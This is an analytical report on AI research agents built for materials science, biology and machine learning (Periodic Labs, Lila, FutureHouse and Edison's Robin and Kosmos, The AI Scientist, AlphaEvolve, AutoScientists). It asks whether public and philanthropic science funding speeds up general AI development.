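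Periodic Labs' answer is to use experimental results to train its models. Its launch statement, *Accelerate science*, describes nature as the environment for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and learns from a score. Contrary Research thinks that synthesizing a material and measuring it could show unambiguously whether a hypothesis is right, without a human or a simulator having to judge.

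As a simplified example of one round, suppose the task is to make a purer sample of a known superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance.

1. The model reads the relevant papers and past results, runs simulations, and writes eight recipes, each with its own powders, proportions, temperature and heating time.
2. Robots carry out all eight and measure the products by X-ray diffraction.
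3. The reward r for each recipe is the fraction of the product that is the intended compound. Say the eight rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, with an average of 0.35.
4. Training compares each recipe with the average. The best one gets a weight of 0.9 − 0.35 = +0.55 and the worst gets 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.25.
5. The model's parameters θ then change in proportion to Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(recipeᵢ), where π is the probability that the model gives to writing that recipe and r̄ is the average reward. Reasoning that led to the recipe with 0.9 becomes more likely, and reasoning that led to the failures becomes less likely.

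A later version could reward the temperature at which the sample starts to superconduct, which is closer to the company's real aim. Apart from the source of the reward, the formula is the one AI companies use, with refinements, to train models on programming tasks.

The new source is slow. Eight furnace runs can easily take a day, and in that time a model learning to program could receive many thousands of scores. The simulations therefore come first, to weed out bad ideas before any furnace runs. The company's models also keep analyzing old experimental data while new experiments run, according to 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

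Experimental results are also more ambiguous than Contrary Research suggests. The program that identifies compounds from X-ray patterns can make mistakes, as the A-Lab's correction showed. If it reports a compound that a recipe didn't produce, training reinforces whatever misled the program. Four doubtful results out of 40 are a modest problem for a paper, but a similar rate may be a larger problem for a model that makes thousands of attempts and learns to repeat whatever scores well.

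### What Periodic had shown by late 2026

In September 2026, Periodic announced its first model, Periodic Neon, a language model with about a trillion parameters that interprets X-ray patterns. The sample is typically a mixture of several substances with overlapping peaks, and the model must work out which ones are present. Neon solved 55.3% of 134 problems that Periodic had selected because experts find them hard, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved about 40%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored below Neon and cost roughly $7 per problem, compared with $4 for Neon.

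Periodic wrote the test, chose the problems and built the software tools that all the models used, so it could have favored its own model, even unintentionally. As a precaution, it also tested the models on another 198 problems from chemical systems it had kept out of the training data. Neon again came first, though the company acknowledges that these problems were easier. The 15-point gap on the original 134 problems is also unlikely to be luck. Neon is probably better than general models at this task, and a few months of private laboratory data probably account for much of the difference.

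The result does not yet test the larger idea, because identifying a substance from its X-ray pattern is one step in the loop, and a model can learn to do it from existing measurements. Designing a better superconductor and learning from the outcome is much harder, and Periodic had not announced a new superconductor by then.

The training recipe is the general part of this work. 网易 describes further training on a mixture of scientific papers, code and experimental data, followed by reinforcement learning, and both stages are familiar to AI companies. Periodic's specialized software solved 3.8 times as many problems as a setup based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with standard X-ray tools, at a similar cost per problem. The expertise built into such tools is of no use to someone training a chatbot. Maini (2026) describes a plan to start with superconductors and then offer the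 model to any advanced manufacturer whose researchers read papers, run simulations and test samples. A model that can do all of that would be closer to a general research agent than Neon is.

### Lila Sciences

Lila Sciences, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar plan for a wider range of fields. Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that created the vaccine maker Moderna, started the company and announced it in March 2025 with $200 million. By October 2025 Lila had raised another $350 million, some of it from Nvidia's investment arm. Its backing is also overwhelmingly private, though it has a grant from the British government.

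Lila aims to build what it calls scientific superintelligence. Its models propose experiments in biology, chemistry and materials, automated laboratories run them, and the results are used for further training. For example, a model might propose a batch of antibodies and be rewarded for how strongly each one binds to its target. At its launch the company reported new antibodies and new materials for capturing carbon dioxide. These results provide little evidence about whether the training makes a model more capable in other areas. But that question matters more for Lila than for Periodic, because Lila's work is broader. A model that learns to plan experiments in three sciences is more likely to learn skills that carry over to other fields, including machine learning, than one that only reads X-ray patterns.

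### Better chips and new training methods

Materials research could speed up AI R&D by improving chips. Periodic's launch statement mentions accelerating Moore's Law, the long-running trend toward more transistors per chip, and the company began by helping a chip manufacturer with heat. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether language models can find insulating materials that conduct heat well. Such materials would let manufacturers stack memory directly on top of processors, which Discovered Materials expects to cut the energy needed to move each bit of data by a factor of 10 to 100. All seven models tested found new candidates by calculation, led by GPT-5.6 Sol with an average of four per run, but only one candidate from any of them had a plausible route to being made. General models can therefore already do GNoME's part of the job to some extent, but most candidates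 still fail at the synthesis stage.

AI companies are paying for this research themselves. Dina (2026), in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*, reports that the British start-up CuspAI has more than 45 partners, including Samsung. Orbital Industries, whose founder came from DeepMind, is selling its first two products to data centers, according to Fortune (2026). The equipment maker ATLANT 3D (2026) announced that a large, unnamed AI company had ordered a machine for its own materials laboratory. Given this demand, a grant for chip materials probably adds little that the industry would not have bought anyway.

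Public and private money are hardest to separate in the case of CuspAI, because the British government joined Bezos in its $450 million funding round. Nvidia and Meta are partners of the company, so the government's investment is a fairly direct route from a science budget to AI hardware. But a new material often takes ten years or more to get from a laboratory sample into mass-produced chips, so this kind of spillover matters little if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. Cooling products for data centers could arrive much sooner.

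New training methods could spread faster. Physical experiments are slow, expensive and noisy, and a company that learns to train models on a few hundred such results will have solved a problem that matters well beyond chemistry. AI R&D has the same problem when testing an idea properly means training a large model for weeks. A method for learning more from each furnace experiment might also help AI researchers learn more from each training run. This seems to be the most important way Periodic or Lila could speed up general AI, but so far it is only a possibility. Neon's published results concern X-ray patterns, and a private company has good reason to keep its best methods secret. If it does, those methods would reach other AI companies mainly when its staff change jobs.

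Public laboratories have started building language-model agents as well. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a team of agents that runs a difficult kind of materials simulation from start to finish, so that non-specialist scientists can use it. The agents automate one procedure and introduce no new way of training models, so AI R&D gains almost nothing from them.

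### What general AI gave up

Periodic has also taken people and chips that could have gone to general AI, but not many. Maini counts 64 employees in September 2026, some of them chemists and physicists who would never have worked on chatbots. Neon's final training run used 1,300 of Nvidia's H200 chips at its peak. NetEase compares this with more than 100,000 newer chips for GPT-6 Astra, a figure it attributes to Nvidia's chief executive. On those figures, Periodic used about 1% as many.

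Losing Fedus may have mattered more than losing the chips, because few people have run post-training at a leading AI company. But OpenAI replaced him and kept releasing better models, and he still trains large language models. If Periodic fails or an AI company buys it, he would bring that experience back to general AI, along with several years of work on difficult rewards. Cubuk, by contrast, had worked on materials since about 2020, so his move took hardly anything from general AI and may have brought him closer to it.

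## FutureHouse and Edison Scientific: from a charity's research agent to a company's product

FutureHouse began in 2023 as a charity, unlike Periodic Labs and Lila, which were companies from the start. Donors paid it to build a general research agent for biology. Two years later its founders moved the agent into a new company, Edison Scientific, which now sells it to drug makers.

### Who paid for an AI scientist

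Sam Rodriques, a physicist and bioengineer, founded FutureHouse in San Francisco with Andrew White, a chemical engineer who had helped build ChemCrow, an early language-model agent for chemistry. In *Announcing FutureHouse*, Rodriques (2023) set a ten-year goal of building "semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research". He reasoned that biologists were short of time as well as data. A single experiment can now test tens of thousands of hypotheses, but nobody has time to think up that many, or to read the thousands of biology papers that come out every day.

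Eric Schmidt backed the project from the beginning. FutureHouse credits the Schmidts with making its first two years possible and also names Open Philanthropy, the National Science Foundation and "the AI Safety Institute" as supporters. It gives no amounts for any of them.

The best-documented grant came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, which recommended $2,946,250 over two years for tests of how well language models can do biology research. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* dates the award to March 2024. The money came from Open Philanthropy's program on risks from advanced AI, so its purpose was to measure what models could do in biology rather than to speed up biology research.

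It is less clear which institute FutureHouse means. Britain and the United States both had a government body called the AI Safety Institute. The British one maintains a public library of AI tests that includes FutureHouse's, according to Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, but that does not show that the institute funded FutureHouse. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences, also financed an AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists FutureHouse among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million, and its grant was for tests of AI-designed experiments. An equal share would be about half a million dollars. FutureHouse may have meant this fund, though a separate government grant is also possible.

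### PaperQA, LAB-Bench, Aviary and ether0

FutureHouse's early tools each handled one part of research. PaperQA answers questions by finding scientific papers, picking out the relevant passages and citing them in its answer. ether0 is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through chemistry problems. Edison Scientific, describing its own work, calls PaperQA the first superhuman literature agent and ether0 the first reasoning model in a scientific field.

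LAB-Bench (2024) tests a biologist's everyday skills, such as reading figures, finding database entries, spotting errors in laboratory instructions and planning how to copy a gene into another organism. Its questions were multiple-choice, and within two years the best models were close to the top score on some of them. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with more than 1,900 harder tasks, most of which require the model to find the source and write its own answer. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the old version, depending on the model and the type of task. The tested models date from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

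Programs can score some of these tasks without an answer key. For example, a model may have to design primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark which section of a gene to copy. Many designs are valid, so a program simulates the copying reaction and checks whether it would produce the right section.

Aviary is a set of environments for training language-model agents on such tasks. In each environment, an agent takes actions, such as searching for a paper or running a program, sees the results and receives a score at the end. *Aviary* (2024) describes five environments, three of them scientific. The researchers first trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to copy examples of good behavior. They then used expert iteration, repeatedly having the agent attempt many problems and training the model on the successful attempts. When allowed several attempts at each question,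 the trained agent matched or beat both human experts and the leading models of the time on questions about DNA sequences and recent papers, at much lower cost.

### Robin and a drug for failing eyesight

In May 2025, FutureHouse announced Robin, which combined two literature agents with Finch, an agent that analyzes data. Robin ran on commercial models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia (2026). In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments.

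Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible causes of the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals two at a time to rank them. The top-ranked proposal was to help a layer of cells behind the retina engulf and clear away debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers, Robin listed 30 existing drugs that might do this and ranked them the same way. Human researchers tested five of the top candidates, and one of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased the cells' uptake. After analyzing the results, Robin suggested a second set of drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

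The laboratory evidence was thin at that stage. The experiment used a standard laboratory cell line in a dish and measured the uptake of fluorescent beads, which were easier to get than the real retinal debris Robin had specified. Finch's analysis showed that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment showed a 1.75-fold increase. That difference would matter a great deal to a drug company deciding whether to continue. Finch's answers also vary between runs on the same data, so Robin can run ten analyses and look for a consensus.

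*Nature* published the work in May 2026. In an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques reports another test in human retinal cells and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. The researchers acknowledge that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia (2026).

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording questioned how new the idea was, saying that anyone in the field would have recognized the hypothesis as meaningful, Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. A 2017 review had already discussed ROCK inhibitors for diseases of the retina, and one paper that Robin found showed that Y-27632 helps such cells engulf material. FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form of the disease. But it agreed that this was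 not a "move 37", the unexpected move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that surprised Go experts in 2016.

Robin therefore seems to have connected published facts that specialists could have connected but apparently hadn't. The experiments don't show whether its rankings helped. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a reader of Blekhman suggested checking this by testing a few low-ranked drugs alongside the top ones to see whether the low-ranked ones work less often.

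### A Kosmos run, step by step

Robin was built mainly to find drugs. Its successor, Kosmos, looks for discoveries in a dataset from any field. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a run roughly as follows.

1. A scientist uploads a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes and states a research objective.
2. Kosmos sets up to ten tasks. Literature agents read papers while other agents write and run code to analyze the data, all in parallel.
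3. Summaries of the results go into a "structured world model", which is in effect an organized record of what the run has found so far.
4. Kosmos uses the record to choose the next tasks, and the cycle repeats for up to 12 hours.
5. When the objective appears complete, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

In an average run, the agents carry out 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, read 1,500 papers and run 42,000 lines of code. The shared record makes work on this scale possible, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and earlier agents lost track of the project after too many steps.

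In one run, Kosmos was given data on gene activity in the brains of mice of different ages and asked to explain why neurons in one region are especially vulnerable as the brain gets older. It found that in these neurons, a family of genes that keep a particular fat on the inside of the cell membrane gradually become less active. When the fat appears on the outside, it signals immune cells to eat the neuron. The researchers who collected the data had not noticed the pattern, which also appeared in a separate mouse dataset. This was one of seven findings announced at the launch. Three of the others reproduced results that human scientists had already reached.

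Outside experts checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% to be correct. The share was 85.5% (47 of 55) for statements from data analysis, 82.1% (23 of 28) for statements from the literature, and only 57.9% (11 of 19) for interpretations, which combine the two. With so few interpretations, their true accuracy rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 75%. Mitchener and colleagues think interpretations probably did worse because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones. This is a serious weakness, because scientists would most like to rely on the interpretations.

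The claim that a run does six months' work is weaker. It rests on seven scientists' estimates of how long they would have needed to reach the same findings, which averaged 6.14 months. In the launch announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) concede that such estimates are "intrinsically suspect" and offer a second calculation. At 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, 1,500 papers take 375 hours and 166 analyses take 332, or about 4.1 months in total at 174 working hours a month. But a good scientist would not read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question, so the calculation mostly measures how much Kosmos did. The better evidence is that the three findings it reproduced had each taken people about four months, though not necessarily full-time.

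### The move to Edison Scientific

FutureHouse announced Edison on November 5, 2025, the same day as Kosmos. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) explain that six of the ten largest drug companies had asked about the agents and that users of the free platform wanted more capacity than FutureHouse could give them. They thought that payment systems and customer support were a poor use of charitable money, and that investors could provide much more capital.

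Six weeks later Edison raised $70 million in a round led by the venture firms Triatomic Capital and Spark Capital. *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science* (Rodriques and White, 2025) also mentions the chief executives of several leading AI companies among the individual investors. The company had 50 employees by the time of the talk *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale*.

Some of FutureHouse's staff moved to Edison, along with FutureHouse's platform and the AI systems on it. FutureHouse kept access to the technology. Donors probably paid for much of Kosmos as well, since it builds on Robin and was ready the day Edison launched. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026), on Edison's research site, describes the *Nature* study as the work of "our team", although FutureHouse built the system.

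Rodriques and White promised "strict controls" against self-dealing when they announced that they would run both organizations for the time being. They did not explain what the controls were, what Edison paid for the technology, or whether FutureHouse received shares. FutureHouse describes the two as independent, with separate missions, operations and governance. But they share an office, and in 2026 Milken Institute's *Samuel Rodriques* still listed Rodriques as chief executive of both. According to Edison Scientific, Tony Kulesa, a founding member of FutureHouse's board, is now Edison's executive director and a partner at Pillar VC, which invested in Edison. The unpublished terms matter because people with a stake in Edison had influence at the charity, though none of this shows that anyone acted improperly.

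FutureHouse now funds scientists more than it builds agents. It offers fellowships to recent PhDs and postdoctoral researchers, who run their own projects with AI tools, computing and help from engineers. Fellows can also work in university laboratories, where FutureHouse pays their stipends and the university keeps the intellectual property.

Edison has concentrated on medicine. It announced a partnership with the drug company Incyte in May 2026. In June, it agreed to help Population Health Partners, an investment firm, start new biotechnology companies (Edison Scientific, 2026). A deal with Pfizer followed in October, according to Simplify's *Edison Scientific*, a company profile on a job site. Under the deal, Kosmos will work with Pfizer's own data on cancer, immunology and other areas.

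### What could help AI R&D

The DNA tests, Robin's method of choosing drugs and ether0's chemistry training are specific to the life sciences or chemistry, but most of the rest is general. PaperQA can search papers on any subject, Aviary can hold any task that a program can score, and Kosmos's analysis agents write ordinary code. The world model may be the most useful part, because an AI engineer who runs hundreds of experiments needs a good record of the results.

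There is little sign so far that anyone has used Kosmos for AI R&D. The seven findings announced at its launch are all in biology, medicine and materials science. Sakana AI's AI Scientist, by contrast, works only on machine learning. A researcher could upload the results of past training runs to Kosmos and ask why some models learned faster. But Kosmos analyzes existing data, whereas much of AI R&D consists of writing and running code for new experiments. The leading AI companies have their own agents for this work.

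LAB-Bench has reached those companies more directly. Laurent and colleagues cite LAB-Bench results that appear in the system cards for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the documents in which developers report a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI also rewrote the benchmark's questions about laboratory instructions so that models had to write their own answers. Open Philanthropy's grant has achieved its purpose if a developer learns before a release that its model can troubleshoot dangerous experiments.

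The same tests can also guide training. Laurent and colleagues want LABBench2 to help advance AI tools, and a program can score many of its DNA problems. Some of the skills it tests, such as finding the right table in a long document, are also useful outside biology. But I expect the effect on general models to be small, because AI companies already have vast numbers of tasks of this kind in programming and mathematics.

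Aviary's methods are more general, and its code is free for anyone to use. But expert iteration was already a known technique, and by the end of 2024 the leading companies were training their own models by reinforcement learning. The code probably helped universities and start-ups more than it helped the leading companies.

Edison could still contribute through its own research. Rodriques and Hinks report that Kosmos is more likely to follow spurious correlations in longer runs, and that the company is working on better underlying language models to prevent this. A solution would help any agent that works on long projects, including in AI R&D. As at Periodic, secrecy could slow the spread of such a method, but Edison has ties to AI companies. Its investors include the heads of some of them, and one of the researchers behind LABBench2 also consults for Anthropic.

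The donors' money probably brought all this forward by months rather than years. Rodriques and colleagues went from the idea of Robin to a finished paper in only two and a half months, and *Nature* published Google's Co-Scientist on the same day as Robin. Other groups could clearly build similar systems once the language models were good enough. So far, FutureHouse has gained much more from general AI than it has contributed to it.

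### Faster cures and the limits of a grant

Rodriques and White want cures for all diseases by mid-century and argue that science is too slow to deliver them. Ghareeb and colleagues give examples of avoidable delay. Dabrafenib, a cancer drug, may also prevent hearing loss. Researchers understood how the drug works by 2010 but found this second use only ten years later, through a large screening experiment. For ketamine, the delay was 22 years. An agent that reads across fields might have made such connections much earlier, and a specialized model could not have. If even a few of these cases are typical, refusing to build general agents means more illness and death.

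Blekhman doubts that agents will speed up medicine much, because reading and thinking take up little of a project's time. Grants, ethical approval, animal breeding and the recruitment of patients take far longer. The argument rests on Amdahl's law:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the project's time that the agent affects and s is how much faster it makes that part. If reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time, making them 100 times faster speeds up the whole project by only about 5%.

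This is a problem for the founders' case, because slow tests hold back AI R&D less than biology. If a similar agent could take over, say, half of the work in an AI project, the same hundredfold gain would make the project almost twice as fast. Drug repurposing may gain more than most medical research, because the long delay is often in noticing that an existing drug might treat another disease, and an approved drug has already passed many safety tests.

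Rodriques saw general progress as partly a goal. The 2023 announcement called an AI scientist a key step toward "more capable and better-aligned general intelligences". To that extent, a gain in general capability would not be a spillover. The announcement explains why scientific reasoning should make AI more capable, but gives no separate reason why it should make AI better aligned.

A donor who wanted FutureHouse to advance medicine but not general AI would have had trouble enforcing that condition. A grant agreement binds the organization that signs it, and Edison did not exist when donors made most of the grants. American law limits how much a charity can enrich its insiders, but a company can still buy an agent at a fair price and use it for purposes the donors would have opposed. To prevent this, FutureHouse would have had to put the donors' conditions into its agreement with Edison.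 Even then, the conditions would not have covered the code for Robin and Aviary, which anyone can download.

In 2023 Rodriques described nonprofit status as an advantage because it left FutureHouse free to ignore short-term targets such as drugs and to put responsible use first. Edison now works mainly on drugs. That is fairly reassuring for someone worried about AI R&D, since Pfizer has no use for an agent that designs better language models, but the reassurance depends on who Edison's customers are. The founders have promised a free tier and controls on self-dealing, and Edison could sell Kosmos to an AI company without breaking either promise.

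## Research agents applied to AI: The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve

FutureHouse's agents have done little for AI R&D so far, but other research agents have worked on it directly. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with several universities, writes machine-learning papers. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved results in pure mathematics and sped up Gemini's training. AutoScientists, a team of agents developed with a good deal of biomedical funding, has tuned the training of a small language model. These systems provide some of the most direct evidence on whether skill at science carries over to AI R&D.

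### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

The AI Scientist is a program that relies on commercial language models, calling them in a set order and passing the results from one to the next. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version that extends code supplied by a person and another that writes its own code from scratch.

1. OpenAI's o3 proposes research ideas on a broad topic, each with a hypothesis and a method. It searches the scientific literature as it goes, to avoid repeating published work.
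2. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code for an experiment and runs it. If the code crashes, the model reads the error message and tries again. Working experiments become branches of a tree, and the system extends the most promising branches, several at a time. It first tunes the settings, then carries out the main plan, and finally removes components one by one to see which of them mattered.
3. Another model turns the notes and plots into a paper in the standard conference format, and a model that can read images checks the figures for problems such as missing legends.
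4. An automated reviewer scores the paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

The process takes anywhere from several hours to more than 15 hours. Lu and colleagues chose machine learning because its experiments "typically occur entirely on the computer". In chemistry, the second step would need a robotic laboratory.

Lu and colleagues rely on the automated reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist. It writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into one decision. The team tested it on submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. On 2025 papers, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, so guessing would score about 50%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment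 at another conference, where two committees judged the same papers.

The automated reviewer and human reviewers made very different errors, though. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for humans. Humans more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting papers that the other committee had accepted. A weak paper therefore has a much better chance of acceptance with the automated reviewer than with people.

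### Three papers at a workshop

The team also submitted three of the system's papers for human review at an ICLR workshop in 2025, with the organizers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold. The paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's focus on ideas that hadn't worked. The organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned to do with any AI-written submission.

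The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. At a 70% rate, the workshop would accept about two of three typical submissions on average, and one or none about a fifth of the time. So the AI papers did a little worse than average, though three papers are too few to say much.

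People had also chosen the three papers by picking the most promising outputs at each stage, although they did not edit the code or the text. The system's success rate per attempt must therefore have been lower than one in three. Its common failures included underdeveloped or incorrectly implemented ideas, duplicated figures and citation errors.

Some of these failures are probably less common now, because the models behind them date from mid-2025 or earlier. When Lu and colleagues ran the system with models released between 2023 and 2025, newer models produced better papers, and release date accounted for about half the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). The scores came from the lenient automated reviewer, but leniency alone would not produce an upward trend. AI companies paid for those models, and The AI Scientist improved without a new science grant.

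In UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), co-author Shengran Hu suggests that such a system could use its discoveries to improve itself. The published experiments do not include this kind of self-improvement. The human team designed the tree search, and commercial developers supplied the better models.

Public and philanthropic money helped pay for the work. Lu and colleagues thank Schmidt Futures (one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organizations), the Canadian government's research council NSERC, the Vector Institute in Toronto, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program and a private donor. Several of the researchers worked for Sakana AI as employees or consultants. A program that funds professors of AI is presumably meant to advance AI, so its share of the result is not a capabilities spillover. The Schmidt Futures grant is harder to classify, because the researchers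 do not explain what it was for. They released the code, so anyone can use it for AI R&D, whatever the funders intended.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

The AI Scientist is meant to do a researcher's whole job, while AlphaEvolve has the narrower task of improving a program when another program can score the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a loop with two main parts: a language model that proposes changes and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, that scores them.

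Suppose an engineer wants a faster way to multiply matrices on a particular chip.

1. The engineer supplies a program that works and an evaluator that checks whether its answers are right and measures how long it takes.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the best programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. Gemini models write altered versions. A small, fast model tries many ideas, and a larger one makes fewer but better suggestions.
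4. The evaluator runs every new version. Programs with wrong answers score badly, and AlphaEvolve stores the good ones with their scores.
5. The loop starts again from the improved collection.

AlphaEvolve searches for a program p that maximizes a score f(p). To move from matrices to a problem in geometry, the user changes the starting program and f. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that setting up most mathematical problems took only a few hours. In a system like this, skill at science and skill at AI R&D are nearly the same, as long as both kinds of problem have a score.

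AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search may matter less than the name suggests. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that two simpler methods were competitive with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had a $20 budget and used Gemini 2.5 models. If the same is true of AlphaEvolve, its results come mostly from the language model and the evaluator, and other groups can get similar results fairly cheaply once they have a good model.

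### Mathematics and data centers

Google DeepMind's earlier system, AlphaTensor, could only look for ways to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve found a better method than AlphaTensor's for one class of small matrices, and it can also work on chips, power grids and DNA data. The table lists AlphaEvolve's results in science and mathematics alongside those in computing. The 2026 figures come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the first announcement.

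| Task | Reported result | Year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 open problems in mathematics | Equaled the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20% | 2025 |
| Multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 | 2025 |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | 2026 |
| Finding workable settings for power grids | Success rate up from 14% to over 88% | 2026 |
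| Scheduling work in Google's data centers | 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing recovered | 2025 |
| A matrix operation in Gemini | 23% faster, for a 1% cut in training time | 2025 |
| FlashAttention, a common routine in language models | Up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
| An arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips | A simpler design, which Google put into an upcoming chip | 2025 |

The most impressive mathematics is not always the most useful for AI. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, so a method that ran faster on real computers would be valuable. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps for very large n, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the best known upper limit on ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it from 2.371339 to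 2.371177. For matrices with a million rows, this reduction saves about 0.2% of the steps. That estimate ignores the enormous fixed overhead of such methods, which makes them useless on real computers.

AlphaEvolve also accounted for only about 40% of the gain. The researchers designed a new optimization method that produced an improvement of 0.000097, and AlphaEvolve's changes to that method raised it to 0.000162. The researchers' method borrowed recent techniques from machine learning, which is another case of science taking methods from AI.

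In the Gemini result, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. This needed no new theory and is the less interesting discovery for a mathematician, but Google can use it in every training run.

Google paid for all of this work, so no government or foundation caused these gains. But they illustrate the first of the five routes from science to AI R&D, in which the research tool also works on AI. A team working on algorithm discovery built one tool for mathematics and computing, and the tool then improved the training of the models it runs on. A public body that funds a similar tool could see the same effect, and US national laboratories already have access to AlphaEvolve.

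### What a 1% cut in training time is worth

A 1% cut shortens a 100-day training run to 99 days. Google saves about $1 million for every $100 million it would have spent on the run, or it can use that money to train for about 1% longer.

To compare this with ordinary progress, suppose a company quadruples the computing it uses for training every year. One percent more computing is then worth

ln(1.01) / ln(4) ≈ 0.007 years

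or less than three days of normal growth. The 0.7% that AlphaEvolve recovered in the data centers is worth about two more days, if the company uses all of it for AI. These are valuable savings for a company of Google's size, but they hardly change when a given level of AI capability arrives.

More discoveries of this kind would add up slowly, since halving the training time would take 69 separate cuts of 1%. The reported 23% speedup reduced the matrix operation's own time by 19%, which saved 1% of Gemini's total training time. These figures imply that the operation took only about 5% of the total, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

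Savings in engineers' time may be worth more. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize such an operation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. In 2026, it added that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The company now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its next AI chips. If engineers can try ten ideas in the time one used to take, some of those ideas may save much more than 1%.

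Companies with less carefully tuned software can gain more at once. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up its models of the forces between atoms roughly fourfold. Gains like these probably reflect inefficiency in the original code more than progress at the frontier of AI.

AlphaEvolve automates the search for a better score, but people still have to set up the search and choose a score that measures what they want. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a safety problem, describes a typical project. The researchers designed an environment, did a small run and found that the results were worse on data the system had not optimized for. They looked for the cause, started a larger run and then had to fix new computing bottlenecks.

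### AutoScientists: biomedical funding and a language model

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system tested on both science and AI R&D. Its nine agents all run Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysts propose experiments, and the other six agents carry them out. The agents discuss the problem, divide into teams with different approaches, and keep a shared record of every experiment, including failures. If a team makes no progress for a while, the agents can regroup.

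The tests mainly compared AutoScientists with Autoresearch, a single-agent system that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. Both systems used the same underlying coding agent and had the same computing budget for experiments, but AutoScientists used more language-model text, so their total costs were not equal.

The first test was a set of 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, such as predicting whether a drug candidate will disturb the heart's rhythm. Each system had to write and train a model, and its score was its percentile among human entries on a public leaderboard. AutoScientists averaged 74.4 and Autoresearch 66.1, but with standard errors of 6.2 and 7.4, this is only modest evidence that the team of agents is better. The largest difference was in drug discovery, and the two tied on protein engineering.

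In the second test, the agents tuned the training program of a small language model. Each experiment was a five-minute training run on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so a lower score meant better prediction. AutoScientists lowered the score from 0.998 to about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while Autoresearch needed 65. The researchers then started both systems from a version of the program that AutoScientists had already improved. AutoScientists found seven more improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while Autoresearch found none in 100.

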